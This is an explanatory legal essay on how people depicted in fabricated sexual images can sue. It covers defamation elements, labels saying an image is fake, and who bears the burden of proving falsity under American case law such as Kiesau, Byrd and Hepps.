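# Legal Remedies for Fabricated Sexual Images When Proving Them Fake Would Expose the Person Shown

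## How a fabricated sexual image is made, and what rebutting it can cost

A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual picture or video of an identifiable real person, made or altered with software to show something that never happened. Newspapers usually call such pictures deepfakes. The person shown can often sue whoever made or spread the picture, but several of the older legal claims, especially defamation, depend on whether what the picture conveys is false. The most direct way for the plaintiff (the person who sues) to prove this may be to show what her body really looks like, answer questions about her sexual life, or put her name to a picture that carried none, which can invade her privacy again.

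In a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne, 7 percent reported at least one form of AI-generated image abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The figure covers people whose pictures someone made, altered, shared or threatened to release, so it may include cases where the image never reached an audience. It misses anyone who never found out. Men reported the abuse more often than women (10.2 percent against 3.8 percent), but women reported worse effects.

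Publicly posted images show the opposite pattern. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women, but only nine men, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Dunn (2024), in *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes*, had noted that men report being targeted at noteworthy rates, yet images of men seem less likely to appear online. A lawsuit over reputation requires that other people have seen the image, so the plaintiffs are probably mostly women.

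### Three ways of making the image

The method that gave deepfakes their name starts with pictures of the target. The maker trains a model on her face and uses it to replace the face of a performer in a pornographic video. A Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" popularised the technique in 2017 with videos of actresses. It took effort, because the performer had to look at least roughly like the target, as WORLD's *Fake pornography, real victims* explains, and one customer who wanted such a video supplied 491 photographs of a woman's face. Targets did not have to be famous. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, recounts the case of Patrick Carey, a young man in New York who took photographs of more than a dozen women, former classmates, from their social media accounts and put their faces into pornographic videos.

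A face swap puts the plaintiff's face on another person's body. If she can find the source video, she can show that the room and movements are the same but the face is different, without exposing her own body. This may instead harm the performer in the source video. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) note in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* that the largest deepfake site hosted fakes built on footage from GirlsDoPorn, a sex-trafficking case, so the source video can itself be a record of abuse.

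Nudification software takes a photograph of a clothed person, removes the clothing and simulates a body underneath. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) stress in *Traces of Abuse* that any ordinary picture from social media will do. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, give a yearbook photo as an example and say the process takes minutes and no technical skill. The simulated body belongs to no real person, but the face, posture and background come from a real photograph of the plaintiff, which makes the picture more believable to people who know her. She may be able to find the clothed original, which can show that someone altered a picture, but she cannot point to another person whose body is shown.

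The remaining method generates the whole image. Most current tools that do this are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures until they can turn pure noise into a new one. To make the output resemble a particular person, a user can adjust the model on as few as 20 photographs of her, or give a video model a single photograph to animate. With this method, there may be no source footage and no clothed original in the same pose. The model learned what bodies look like from a very large number of pictures, and nobody can trace the result to any one of them.

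A plaintiff's easiest rebuttal is to trace the body in the image to someone else. Only a face swap shows another person's real body, and undressed photographs and wholly AI-generated images have overtaken face swaps. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request and trade these images. They identified 24,105 items: 13,539 images that their software classed as wholly AI-generated, 2,363 undressed photographs, and 8,203 videos, which makers typically produce from one harmless photograph and a text prompt. The study has no category for face swaps, although they dominated the communities that researchers had examined a few years earlier. It covers only one forum, and the share of undressed photographs may well be higher among schoolchildren and others who use phone apps.

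They also make it harder to find out who is responsible. Wyss and colleagues observe that when a former partner posts a real recording, the room, the file's metadata and parts of his own body may help identify him. A generated video contains none of that, and anyone with an internet connection could have made it. The useful evidence (the app, the reference photographs, an early copy of the file) is on the maker's devices or with the company that runs the tool, and an investigator usually has to suspect the right person before getting access to either.

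### What the plaintiff gives up

Self-exposure here means whatever a plaintiff has to reveal or endure to rebut the image. It can involve her body, her sexual history, her name, or renewed circulation of the image, and one lawsuit may involve all four.

The most obvious harm is that the woman shown may have to reveal her own body. A simulated torso will probably lack her scar or birthmark, or have a mole that she does not. To use that mismatch as evidence, someone has to compare the two bodies, which could require a photograph, a doctor's report or her own description under oath. Even then, a defendant (the person sued) can reply that make-up, lighting or retouching hid the mark, and she has to decide whether to reveal more. Euronews (2023) reported that Noelle Martin was 18 when she discovered pornographic pictures online with her face on someone else's body. She knew at once that the body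 was not hers, but a stranger looking at the pictures had no way to know that.

Sexual history becomes an issue because a sexual image conveys more than what a body looks like. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review, identifies two false statements in a typical pornographic deepfake: that the woman engaged in the acts shown, and that she took part in making pornography. Denying the second invites the question of whether she has ever posed for such pictures or sent one to a partner. The truthful answer may be yes, because of a different, private picture. The defendant may also open her past to questioning by arguing that her reputation was already poor and that the image did it little further harm. Revealing that real pictures exist can harm her further. When someone shared real nude photographs of Lori Douglas, a Canadian judge, without her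 consent, it led to an investigation into her fitness to be a judge.

A lawsuit can also expose the victim's name. Court files are normally open to the public, and American courts ordinarily expect people to sue under their own names, although a judge can allow a pseudonym. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which 30.9 percent of those who had experienced image-based sexual abuse had told no one. The survey covered real images as well as fabricated ones and did not ask about lawsuits, but people who have not told even a friend are unlikely to want a public complaint that names them. Some victims have already been identified, as when Carey posted his videos with the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers. Victims whose images have reached only a small circle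 have more to lose, because a court record would connect them with the image for any future employer who runs a search. The Michigan note describes one woman who decided against taking a teaching-certification exam after imagining how she would explain the fakes to a school board.

Renewed circulation is the burden of a lawsuit that the plaintiff controls least. The image becomes an exhibit for lawyers, experts, a judge and perhaps jurors to look at, and press coverage may send other people to find it. Dunn cites interviews and surveys in which victims described the harm as continuing each time someone shared or viewed the images again. Removing the images does not reliably end their circulation. More than a month after authorities seized a prolific deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 of its records through Google, though the links may well have been dead. Mohlin lists these burdens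 among the reasons for preferring criminal law, since civil suits are slow, costly and often retraumatizing, and the defendant may have no money to pay.

### Who must prove what

How much of this a plaintiff has to undergo depends on what she must prove and what she can leave to the other side. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money and sometimes for a court order. To win, she must prove every element of the tort, meaning each fact the law requires her to establish. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, lists the elements of defamation as a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff, publication to someone else without a legal privilege, fault amounting at least to negligence, and either provable financial harm or a type of statement that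 does not require such proof. A picture can count as a statement.

A defence, by contrast, is a fact that the defendant must prove, and it defeats the claim even if the plaintiff has proved every element. The accuracy of an image can be relevant to either an element or a defence. The plaintiff must prove that the image is untrue if falsity is an element, but the defendant must prove that it is accurate if truth is a defence.

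The term "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward some evidence on a point before the other side has to answer. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury, which in most civil cases means showing that the point is more likely true than not (the preponderance of the evidence). Suppose jurors see a convincing nude image, hear the plaintiff deny that it is real and the defendant insist that it is, and think the chances are even. If the plaintiff has the burden of persuasion on falsity, she loses, which gives her a strong reason to offer her body as evidence. She may never need to do so if the defendant has the burden of proving the image real, because he then loses when the chances are even. Evenly balanced cases used to be uncommon for photographs, but they become more likely as fakes improve and fewer of them show the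 body of a performer who can be traced.

What the plaintiff must prove also depends on their standing in public life. A public figure is someone who is widely famous or has stepped into a particular public controversy, and everyone else except public officials is a private figure. Public officials and public figures who sue over statements about their public role must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private figure can generally succeed by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care over whether the statement was true. A plaintiff can easily meet either standard against the person who made the fake, who knows it is fake, but someone who only passed it on may have believed it was real. American courts also ask whether the speech involves a matter of public concern, where First Amendment protection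 is strongest, and this can affect who has to prove falsity.

Most people in these images are probably private figures now. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8 percent of the items in their collection showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. The increase is partly due to where researchers looked, since much of the earlier work centred on MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed only celebrity targets. Cui and colleagues also counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, which is not the legal test. Still, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of requests to the chatbot Grok on X, also found that targets extended well beyond celebrities.

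Several legal claims are available, and they differ in how much they depend on falsity. Defamation covers a false statement that damages reputation. False light covers publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone. Public disclosure of private facts covers publicity for true private information that is highly offensive and of no legitimate public interest. Appropriation covers using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit without permission. Intentional infliction of emotional distress covers outrageous conduct that causes severe distress. Consent-based claims, which come from recent statutes, depend on whether the person shown agreed.

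In a hypothetical case, a school has a clothed staff photograph of a teacher. A parent runs the photograph through a nudify app and posts the resulting nude to an online group for parents at the school, with a caption implying that the picture is real.

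## What a fabricated image says that is false

Suppose the teacher sues the parent for defamation. Publication is the easiest element to prove, because it requires only that someone other than the teacher received the picture, and the parent posted it to a group. If he had made the nude and kept it to himself, she would have no defamation claim, however much it distressed her. George (2024) points out in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* that a maker can also publish a picture through carelessness, by leaving it open on a screen where someone else sees it. Other parents who forward the picture can be liable too, since the law generally treats a person who repeats a defamatory statement as if he had made it himself.

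The teacher could also prove fault, since the parent ran the app himself and knew the picture was fake. Saying he meant it as a joke or a compliment would not help him. As George explains, fault in defamation depends on what the defendant knew about the truth, whereas prosecutors in harassment and stalking cases often have to prove that the defendant meant to hurt someone. If another parent believed the caption and passed the picture on, the teacher would have to show that a reasonable person would have doubted the caption.

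The harm element depends on the state. Special harm means the loss of something with a money value, such as a job. Many courts presume harm from libel (defamation in writing, pictures or other lasting form), so the plaintiff need not prove it. Other courts presume it only for certain accusations, including that someone is unfit for her profession. A nude that a teacher supposedly let circulate among her pupils' parents falls into that category. Courts have also long presumed harm from accusations of "unchastity" against a woman, and some now do the same for men, as a Nevada appeals court did in 2019.

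If the teacher does have to prove special harm, a lost contract would be enough. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, by Kathleen Ross, points to a rule in the *Restatement* that the loss counts whether the employer believed the accusation or simply did not want to deal with someone whose reputation the accusation had damaged. The teacher could therefore prove special harm even if the school believed her denial and let her go only to avoid the fuss.

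The remaining requirement is a false and defamatory statement about her. This requirement brings her body, her past and her name into the case, to an extent that depends on which false statement she sues over.

### Four statements in one picture

The legal test is what a viewer would reasonably understand from the picture. The parents in the group might conclude that the body is hers, that she posed undressed, that she took part in any sexual act shown, and that she let someone record it. All four conclusions are false, but she would need different evidence to refute each one.

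Only the claim that the body is hers depends directly on what she looks like. The obvious way to refute it is to compare the body in the image with her own, but she can use the staff photograph instead. If the nude has the same face, hair, posture and background as that clothed original, the software made everything below the neckline, and nobody has to compare the bodies. This claim may also be the least damaging of the four, because the parents are unlikely to think less of the teacher for the shape of her body.

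The belief that the woman shown undressed for a camera would lower her in viewers' opinion. She can refute it with the staff photograph, the school's record of when it was taken, and the photographer's testimony. Her body is irrelevant, because even if the simulated torso matched hers exactly, she still would not have posed. So her lawyer has good reason to define the false statement in the complaint as "she posed for this picture" and to leave out any allegation about anatomy.

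A fabricated sex video implies that she took part in a sexual act, which a simple nude does not. If the video is a face swap, the source video can disprove this. Without a source video, an alibi is not much use, because the scene has no date, and she may have little to offer beyond her own denial. Disputing the claim could also expose her sexual history, since a defendant will want to ask whether she has ever done what the video shows. The claim can harm her reputation even if the act shown is not one she chose. George recalls that Princess Youssoupoff won an English libel action in 1934 over a film in which Rasputin rapes the character viewers took to be her. The court accepted that a woman's reputation could suffer from a story in which she had done nothing wrong.

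The claim that she let someone record it is separate, because people judge a woman who agreed to be filmed differently from one who was filmed in secret. In the teacher's case, the evidence that she never posed refutes this claim. But it is risky for her to describe the claim too broadly in the complaint. If she once let a partner photograph her nude, "she agreed to this picture" is still false, but "she lets others take nude pictures of her" is arguably true, and a defendant will say that this is the real sting of the image. A later section covers how courts treat accusations that are true in substance, but the wording of the complaint determines how much room he has to make that argument.

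### "They recognise me" and "it is not me"

The teacher also has to prove that the picture is "of and concerning" her, meaning that viewers reasonably understood it to refer to her. This seems awkward for her, because she must produce witnesses who saw the nude and recognised her while also arguing that it does not show her.

A fabricated sexual image can be both about a person and false, because any false statement about a person identifies them and attributes something untrue to them. In the false statement "Mrs Jones stole the money", the name identifies her and the rest accuses her. In a synthetic intimate image, the face identifies the person, and the body and the scene make up the accusation. The plaintiff in *Heshmati v. Wilen*, a 2025 California case that Ross cites, sued over pornographic videos that combined her head with "the bodies of other naked women", a description that covers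 both the identification and the falsehood.

A defendant may still try to exploit the overlap by asking the teacher in front of a jury whether that is her face, her necklace and her classroom wall, and she will have to say yes each time. But he copied all of those from the staff photograph, and an exact match supports her. Two pictures taken on different occasions would differ in details such as the fall of the hair or the angle of the head. If the nude and the staff photograph agree in every such detail, one was copied from the other.

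Identification rarely requires a name. Under the *Restatement*, a statement is about whomever the reader correctly, or "mistakenly but reasonably," understands it to mean. A federal appeals court held in *Fetler v. Houghton Mifflin* (1966) that it is enough if people who knew the plaintiff could tell who was meant. Ross thinks plaintiffs will have no trouble here, since the maker has to supply pictures of the target and friends are often the ones who find the result. That reasoning fits face swaps and photographs altered to undress someone. Someone who typed only a text prompt could more plausibly say that he had nobody in mind and that the likeness is a coincidence, although the test is what viewers reasonably understood.

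Proving recognition is still a burden for her, because she has to ask colleagues, relatives or pupils' parents who have seen the nude to say so under oath, even if she never has to say anything about her body.

### Misleading photographs before generative AI

American courts dealt with doctored and misleading photographs long before anyone could generate one. The Iowa case *Kiesau v. Bantz* is the closest to the teacher's case. Crystal Kiesau was the only woman deputy in a county sheriff's department. With her permission, a school for police dogs had posted a photograph of her on its website, in uniform with her dog in front of a patrol car. In February 2001 another deputy, Tracey Bantz, altered it on his home computer so that she seemed to have pulled up her shirt and exposed her breasts. He showed and emailed it to other officers for about ten months, at first under his own name and later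 anonymously, until the assistant police chief of a nearby town traced it to him.

In *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004), the Iowa Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Wiggins, upheld a jury award to Kiesau of $96,000 in compensatory damages and $60,000 in punitive damages for defamation and invasion of privacy. The court rejected Bantz's arguments that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on parody and on Kiesau's status as a public official. Iowa treats an attack on someone's moral character as libel per se (libel on its face) and presumes that it is false and that it caused harm. The original photograph, which had been published, also showed what Bantz had altered. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Kiesau had to offer evidence about her own body.

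The decision also revived her claims against the county and the sheriff, who was Bantz's father-in-law and had received repeated complaints about him. The trial court had dismissed those claims because she had suffered no physical injury, and the Supreme Court overruled its own earlier case on that point. This gave her a defendant better able to pay than a deputy. The presumptions she relied on later survived a challenge in *Gail Bierman and Beth Weier v. Scott Weier and Author Solutions, Inc* (2013), where the Iowa court declined to abolish libel per se. Justice Wiggins added in that case that a lawsuit is the only way a defamed person can definitely clear their name.

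James Tharpe's case is more difficult because real nude photographs of him existed. Tharpe was a soccer coach and part-time model, according to Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Nude Model Not a Porn Star*, a law-firm article. He alleged that the photographer Rudy Lawidjaja had persuaded him to pose nude by promising not to distribute pictures showing his genitals or buttocks. They fell out after Tharpe refused to give up coaching, move to the Washington area and become Lawidjaja's "house model". Tharpe then sued over communications that called him a "porn star", referred to his employer, and included photographs altered to show him aroused and having ejaculated for the camera.

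In March 2014 Judge Moon, in *Tharpe v. Lawidjaja* (2014), refused to rule for Lawidjaja before trial. He treated the communications as defamatory per se because they implied that Tharpe was unfit to coach young people. The judge had yet to try the case, so the ruling does not establish that Tharpe won. It does suggest that a plaintiff who has really posed nude can still sue over an image that falsely implies he did something else. The difference between a nude model and a porn star was enough for Tharpe's claim to proceed. A plaintiff whose former partner holds a genuine picture of her could make a similar argument, but she would have to acknowledge that picture, as Tharpe did.

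A jury awarded Julian Byrd $10,000 over an altered photograph, but he ultimately lost his case because of its caption. Byrd, a professional model, had made a V-for-victory sign in an advertisement for Viceroy cigarettes. *Hustler* reprinted the picture in January 1978 with one finger airbrushed out, so that he appeared to be making an obscene gesture. A caption directly underneath explained that readers might remember him with two fingers raised and that the person who sent in the picture had been unable to resist changing it. Byrd sued for libel and false light, claiming that readers would think he had posed for the picture as printed. An expert testified that the advertisers who hired him for his wholesome image would not want a rebel.

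The Florida appeals court reversed Byrd's award. In *Byrd v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.*, Judge Hurley (1983) reasoned that a picture and its caption have to be read together, and that no ordinary reader of the two could think Byrd had posed that way. The false-light claim failed for the same reason. But Hurley accepted that, without the caption, the retouched picture would have given the impression that Byrd posed for it. The teacher would sue over the same false statement, and Byrd could prove it false with the original advertisement. *Byrd* therefore helps a plaintiff when the image circulates as real but hurts her when the maker openly says that he altered it.

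*Burton v. Crowell* went further in the plaintiff's favour than any of these, although nobody had altered the photograph. Crawford Burton, a well-known amateur steeplechase rider, was paid to pose for a Camel cigarette advertisement. One picture showed him carrying his saddle after a race, with a loose white strap hanging from it that looked like part of his body. The slogan "Get a lift with a Camel" appeared nearby. Time's *Camel Jockey* reported that the National Steeplechase and Hunt Association ordered him to hand in his amateur licence, and that the first of his lawsuits asked for $75,000. The trial judge dismissed it.

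In *Burton v. Crowell Pub. Co* (1936), Judge Learned Hand sent the case back for trial. He agreed that no viewer could believe Burton was deformed or had exposed himself, because everybody would see that the camera had made a mistake. The picture therefore asserted "nothing whatever about the plaintiff". He still called it a libel, because it exposed Burton to overwhelming ridicule and he might be known for it indefinitely. The publisher objected that a libel must be capable of being true or false, since truth is always a defence. Hand replied that the law excuses true statements because it values truth more than reputation, so a publisher has no excuse where there is nothing true to protect. Burton's consent to pose did not matter either, since he could not have expected this result.

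If Hand is right, a defamation plaintiff can win without proving that anything is false, and so avoids the problem of self-exposure. But he wrote in 1936, almost thirty years before the Supreme Court began applying the First Amendment to libel, and he admitted he had found very little authority on the point. Courts since then have generally required a false statement of fact, which Hurley called indispensable in *Byrd*, so relying on *Burton* is now risky.

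### When the maker says it is fake

Many of these images circulate with a caption, watermark, or website name indicating that they are fabricated. Whether such a label defeats a claim is probably the most important open question about the scope of defamation law here, because a maker can add one in seconds.

The usual view is that a viewer who knows software produced the image will not conclude that the woman posed for it, so she has no false statement to sue over in defamation. *Byrd* directly supports this view. George quotes several writers who agree, including Jessica Ice, who argues that any indication of fakery would give a good-faith creator an easy defense, and Aasha Shaik, who thinks it would be "trivially easy" for creators to put the word "fake" in the title. Shaik concludes that defamation misses the real wrong, which is the lack of consent.

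George disagrees. In her view, the word "fake" describes only how someone made the image and does not change what viewers learn, or think they learn, about the woman. Makers work hard to remove glitches that would show an image is fake, and the DeepNude app advertised that it revealed the truth hidden under clothing. She also cites research by the sociologist Matthew Ezzell, who found that viewers of ordinary pornography know the performers are acting and still regard the sex as real. After a deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread in 2018, strangers wrote to ask her rates for sex. George argues that a viewer can know a video is synthetic and still form beliefs about what the woman's body looks like and what she enjoys.

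She then has to deal with cases in which courts dismissed sexual material as obvious fantasy. In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), an appeals court overturned a jury's $26 million award to a former Miss Wyoming over a story in which a beauty queen's oral sex makes a man levitate. The court reasoned that nobody could believe the story. George observes that the material in such cases was unrealistic and usually physically impossible. Pornographic deepfakes, by contrast, attract viewers because they look possible.

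That distinction works well against a defendant who calls a realistic, unlabelled video a parody. It is less convincing when the image is clearly labelled, since the picture in *Byrd* was also perfectly believable and the caption still defeated the claim. George's other authorities do not fully resolve this problem. She reads *Tharpe* as a case in which altered photographs were defamatory although they were plainly faked, but the text with them called Tharpe a porn star, and the case had no disclosure like the one in *Byrd*. *Burton* does support her, with the weakness already described.

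George's argument also creates a problem for the plaintiff. If the label removes "she posed for this", the remaining false statement is something like "this is what she looks like naked" or "this is what she enjoys". A plaintiff can hardly refute either without evidence about her body or her sexual life. A parent who posted the teacher's nude with the words "AI's guess at what's under the cardigan" might be liable on George's theory, but the staff photograph would no longer settle the matter, because he never denied using it. She would have to show that the guess was wrong, which would require the self-exposure she can avoid when an image is unlabelled.

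Survey evidence supports George on the harm more than on the law. In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace ran three studies, the main one with a representative sample of American adults. They varied whether a deepfake video was pornographic and whether it was labeled as fictional. Labels made participants judge non-pornographic deepfakes much less harshly, but not pornographic ones. A follow-up study found people considered deepfake pornography as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent. Ross adds that the participants strongly expected a pornographic deepfake to affect the target's job prospects and reputation.

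These opinions concern hypothetical videos and were collected when the technology was cruder and less familiar. They measure what people condemn, not what viewers believe about a particular woman after watching a labelled video of her, which is what would matter to a defamation court. Kugler and Pace did not draw George's conclusion from these opinions. They accepted that a label would generally prevent defamation liability, and argued that the law should treat pornographic deepfakes like other intimate images shared without consent.

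A fabrication can also lose its label when someone crops out the caption, or copies a video from a site where everybody knows the content is fake to one where nobody does. Ross argues that a person who does this knowingly turns an admitted fabrication into a defamatory statement of fact, creating liability that may not have existed before. The original maker may also be liable, because the *Restatement* holds a publisher responsible for harm from repetition that he could reasonably have expected. A court could easily find that a parent who posts a labelled nude of a teacher to a large chat group should expect somebody to forward it without the label. To prove the unlabelled picture false, the teacher would again rely on evidence that she never posed.

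### Whether people ought to think less of her

Even an unlabelled and plainly false image has to be defamatory, meaning that it would lower the plaintiff in the eyes of a substantial and respectable part of the community. Courts have regularly held that calling someone promiscuous or a pornographic performer is defamatory. Ross worries about a different line of cases, in which judges ask both whether the accusation would lower a person's standing and whether it *should*.

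Courts have long refused to treat it as defamatory to call someone a police informant, because decent people do not think less of informants. In 1978 a Delaware court applied this rule to a prisoner who said a television station had endangered his life by falsely calling him an FBI informant. More recently, judges have used similar reasoning to avoid endorsing prejudice. In *Albright v. Morton* (2004) a federal court in Massachusetts refused to treat a false statement that a man was gay as defamatory per se, because this would give legal force to the view that gay people are second-class citizens. In 2017 a Los Angeles court ruled against the fitness instructor Richard Simmons, whom the *National Enquirer* had falsely described as undergoing a sex change. The court accepted that many people are hostile to transgender people, but declined to validate that hostility by recognising the harm.

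A defendant could extend this reasoning to the teacher, arguing that posing nude is not wrong and that a court awarding damages for the suggestion that she did would confirm that women who pose nude deserve contempt. Ross considers this argument plausible enough that some court may accept it, though her examples involve other kinds of accusation.

Ross's main objection is that the test lets a defendant benefit from the prejudice he used. She imagines a civil suit against Patrick Carey, the New York man who posted fakes of his former classmates. Carey had said that he enjoyed the way the site's users shamed the women, but under this test he could tell the judge that nobody ought to be ashamed of a nude photograph. A plaintiff from a conservative religious community who had lost her friends and a job would still lose the case. Ross also doubts that judges should decide which of a community's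 moral views deserve recognition.

Supporters of the test make the serious point that legal rulings carry symbolic weight and harm other people when they treat a characteristic as shameful. Ross answers that a judge can find that an accusation damaged someone's reputation without agreeing that it should have. Courts have done this for decades. In *Grant v. Reader's Digest* (1945), Hand held that calling a lawyer a Communist agent could be libellous, reasoning that a man may value his reputation even among people whose moral standards are not the prevailing ones. Kenneth Simons, a legal scholar on whom Ross relies, also doubts that changing the scope of defamation would do much to reduce discrimination.

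A narrower version of the test would burden plaintiffs less. The court in *Albright* objected to *presuming* harm from such a statement but left open a claim based on specific, proven harm. Ross calls this compromise sensible, although she notes that courts have not kept to it. Under this version, the teacher could still sue, but the court would no longer presume that the nude had damaged her. She would have to prove the lost contract, probably through testimony from the school about who saw the picture and what they said.

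## Who has to prove truth or falsity

Under the old common law, the teacher would only have had to allege that the nude was false, and the court would have treated it as false unless the parent proved it was real. Lawyers call this rule the presumption of falsity. A Massachusetts trial court described it in *Gilbert v. Bernard* (1995) before explaining how far the Supreme Court had changed it. The First Amendment has removed the presumption from most suits against the press, but some states still apply it to private disputes, and the teacher's case is probably one.

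### Reasons for the presumption

The presumption of falsity follows from the presumption that people have good reputations until somebody shows otherwise. In *Joseph E. Toler v. Sud-Chemie, Inc* (2014), a factory supervisor sued after coworkers accused him of racist remarks. Chief Justice Minton of the Kentucky Supreme Court explained that the law presumes an accusation false because it does not presume misconduct.

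It is also more practical to make the accuser prove the accusation, because he chose to make it and should have some basis for it, while the accused person may otherwise have to prove that something never happened. The teacher cannot produce witnesses to her entire adult life to show that she never posed nude.

The history of the truth defence also helps explain the rule. Jeffrey Helmreich notes, in an abstract posted under the heading The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, that until the late eighteenth century the law often treated defamation as a wrong even when it was true. Truth later became a complete defence, but as an excuse for something otherwise wrongful, and people who rely on an excuse usually have to prove it. Massachusetts retains part of the older view in a statute that allows a plaintiff to recover for a true libel if the defendant published it out of ill will.

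The Media Law Resource Center, an American association for media lawyers, quotes an English textbook that calls it "absurd" to presume every defamation false (MLRC, 2023). The textbook objects that a trial starts from the often mistaken assumption that the claimant has a spotless character, which the press then has to disprove with admissible evidence. This objection is serious when it comes from a newspaper with a nervous source, but much weaker when it comes from someone who made the picture himself, because he already knows whether it is real.

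### *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps*

The Supreme Court began to cut back the presumption of falsity in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), where it required public officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct to prove actual malice. The Court reasoned that critics who have to prove the truth of everything they say will hold back even true statements, because they doubt they can prove them in court or fear the expense. Public officials and public figures therefore have to prove falsity as well as fault. Until 1986, the Court left open whether private people also had to prove falsity.

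The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question in *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986). Maurice Hepps was the main shareholder of a company that franchised "Thrifty" stores, which sold beer, soft drinks and snacks. Between May 1975 and May 1976, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran five articles linking the chain to organised crime and alleging that it used those links to influence state government. Hepps and the companies sued. Pennsylvania law required the newspaper to prove truth, but after hearing all the evidence the trial judge ruled this unconstitutional and told the jury that the plaintiffs had to prove falsity. The jury found for the newspaper. Pennsylvania's highest court ordered a new trial under the old rule, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

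Justice O'Connor's majority opinion focused on cases where the evidence cannot show whether a statement is true. In those cases, some people will lose although the accusation was false if the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and some speakers will pay damages although they told the truth if the defendant has it. Courts cannot know how often either error occurs, because all the speech affected is "unknowably true or false." O'Connor concluded that, when a newspaper writes about a matter of public concern, the Constitution requires courts to risk protecting some false speech rather than deter true speech. A private plaintiff seeking damages from a media defendant for speech on a matter of public concern must therefore prove falsity. In *KBMT Operating Company, LLC v. Minda Lao Toledo*, the Texas Supreme Court later described this burden as proving that the gist of the statements was not substantially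 true.

O'Connor thought the change would add only slightly to the plaintiff's work. A private plaintiff already had to prove fault, and evidence that a reporter was careless usually includes evidence that he got the story wrong. The same overlap helps the teacher if she can show that the parent ran the staff photograph through a nudify app, since that proves both that the picture is false and that he knew it. The overlap does not help her if she cannot find out who made the picture.

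Justice Stevens, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justices White and Rehnquist, answered that the new rule could benefit only defendants at fault, because a plaintiff must prove at least negligence anyway. Stevens also worried about deliberate lies built from "statements that can be neither verified nor disproved." Records disappear, memories fade, and there may have been no eyewitnesses. Hepps had faced an accusation that depended on the character and conduct of another man, Joseph Scalleat, and could do little more than deny knowing about Scalleat's employment. Pennsylvania's shield law, which let reporters refuse to name their sources, made his task harder, as O'Connor acknowledged.

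A fully generated nude with no source footage fits Stevens's description well, except that the teacher knows for certain that the picture is fake, while Hepps could not know everything about Scalleat. The majority treats the uncertainty as something nobody can change, but she could often remove it by revealing her own body.

### What the Court left open

The holding in *Hepps* covers media defendants, and O'Connor expressly left open whether the same rule applies to nonmedia defendants. Justices Brennan and Blackmun, whose votes she needed for a majority, wrote separately that they saw no basis for distinguishing between the two. The Supreme Court left the question open again in 1990, and lower courts have not all followed Brennan. The headline of MLRC's *Non-Media Defendant Must Prove Truth in Private Figure Libel Case* (2015) reports a ruling that required the defendant to prove truth even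 though the subject was a matter of public concern. Since the parent is not a journalist, the teacher could rely on such rulings if a court decided that her case involved a public issue.

O'Connor also left open whether a state could offer a plaintiff a judgment declaring the speech false without awarding damages. Such a judgment might suit a victim who mainly wants an official finding to show an employer, particularly if the image's maker has no money. Justice White had argued a year earlier that the Constitution does not forbid such judgments.

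The leading decision on private matters is *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985). A credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. In fact, one of the contractor's former workers had filed, and a 17-year-old employee of the agency had mistakenly attributed the bankruptcy to the company. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without a proper finding of actual malice. The Court had forbidden such awards in earlier cases about public issues, but it upheld this one because the credit report was not about a matter of public concern and speech on private matters has less constitutional value.

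*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* concerned damages and did not decide who proves falsity. O'Connor nevertheless cited it in *Hepps* as an example of a private dispute, writing that when a private person sues over a purely private matter, the Constitution does not necessarily require any change to at least some of the common-law rules. State courts have read this as allowing them to keep the presumption of falsity.

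The burden therefore depends on who the plaintiff is and what the speech is about:

| Plaintiff | Matter of public concern | Matter of private concern |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | The plaintiff proves falsity, and also proves actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. | Unsettled. The Supreme Court has stated in general terms that public figures must prove falsity, but in cases about public issues. |
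| Private figure | The plaintiff proves falsity against a media defendant. Courts may differ where the defendant is not part of the media. | State law decides. In several states the defendant proves truth. |

### States that still presume falsity

States disagreed about who has the burden of proof before *Hepps* and still do. The opinions in that case cite decisions from Wisconsin and Tennessee that required the defendant to prove truth, and one from Virginia that required the plaintiff to prove falsity. In 1979, North Carolina's appeals court also required a private plaintiff to prove falsity, according to the North Carolina Press Association.

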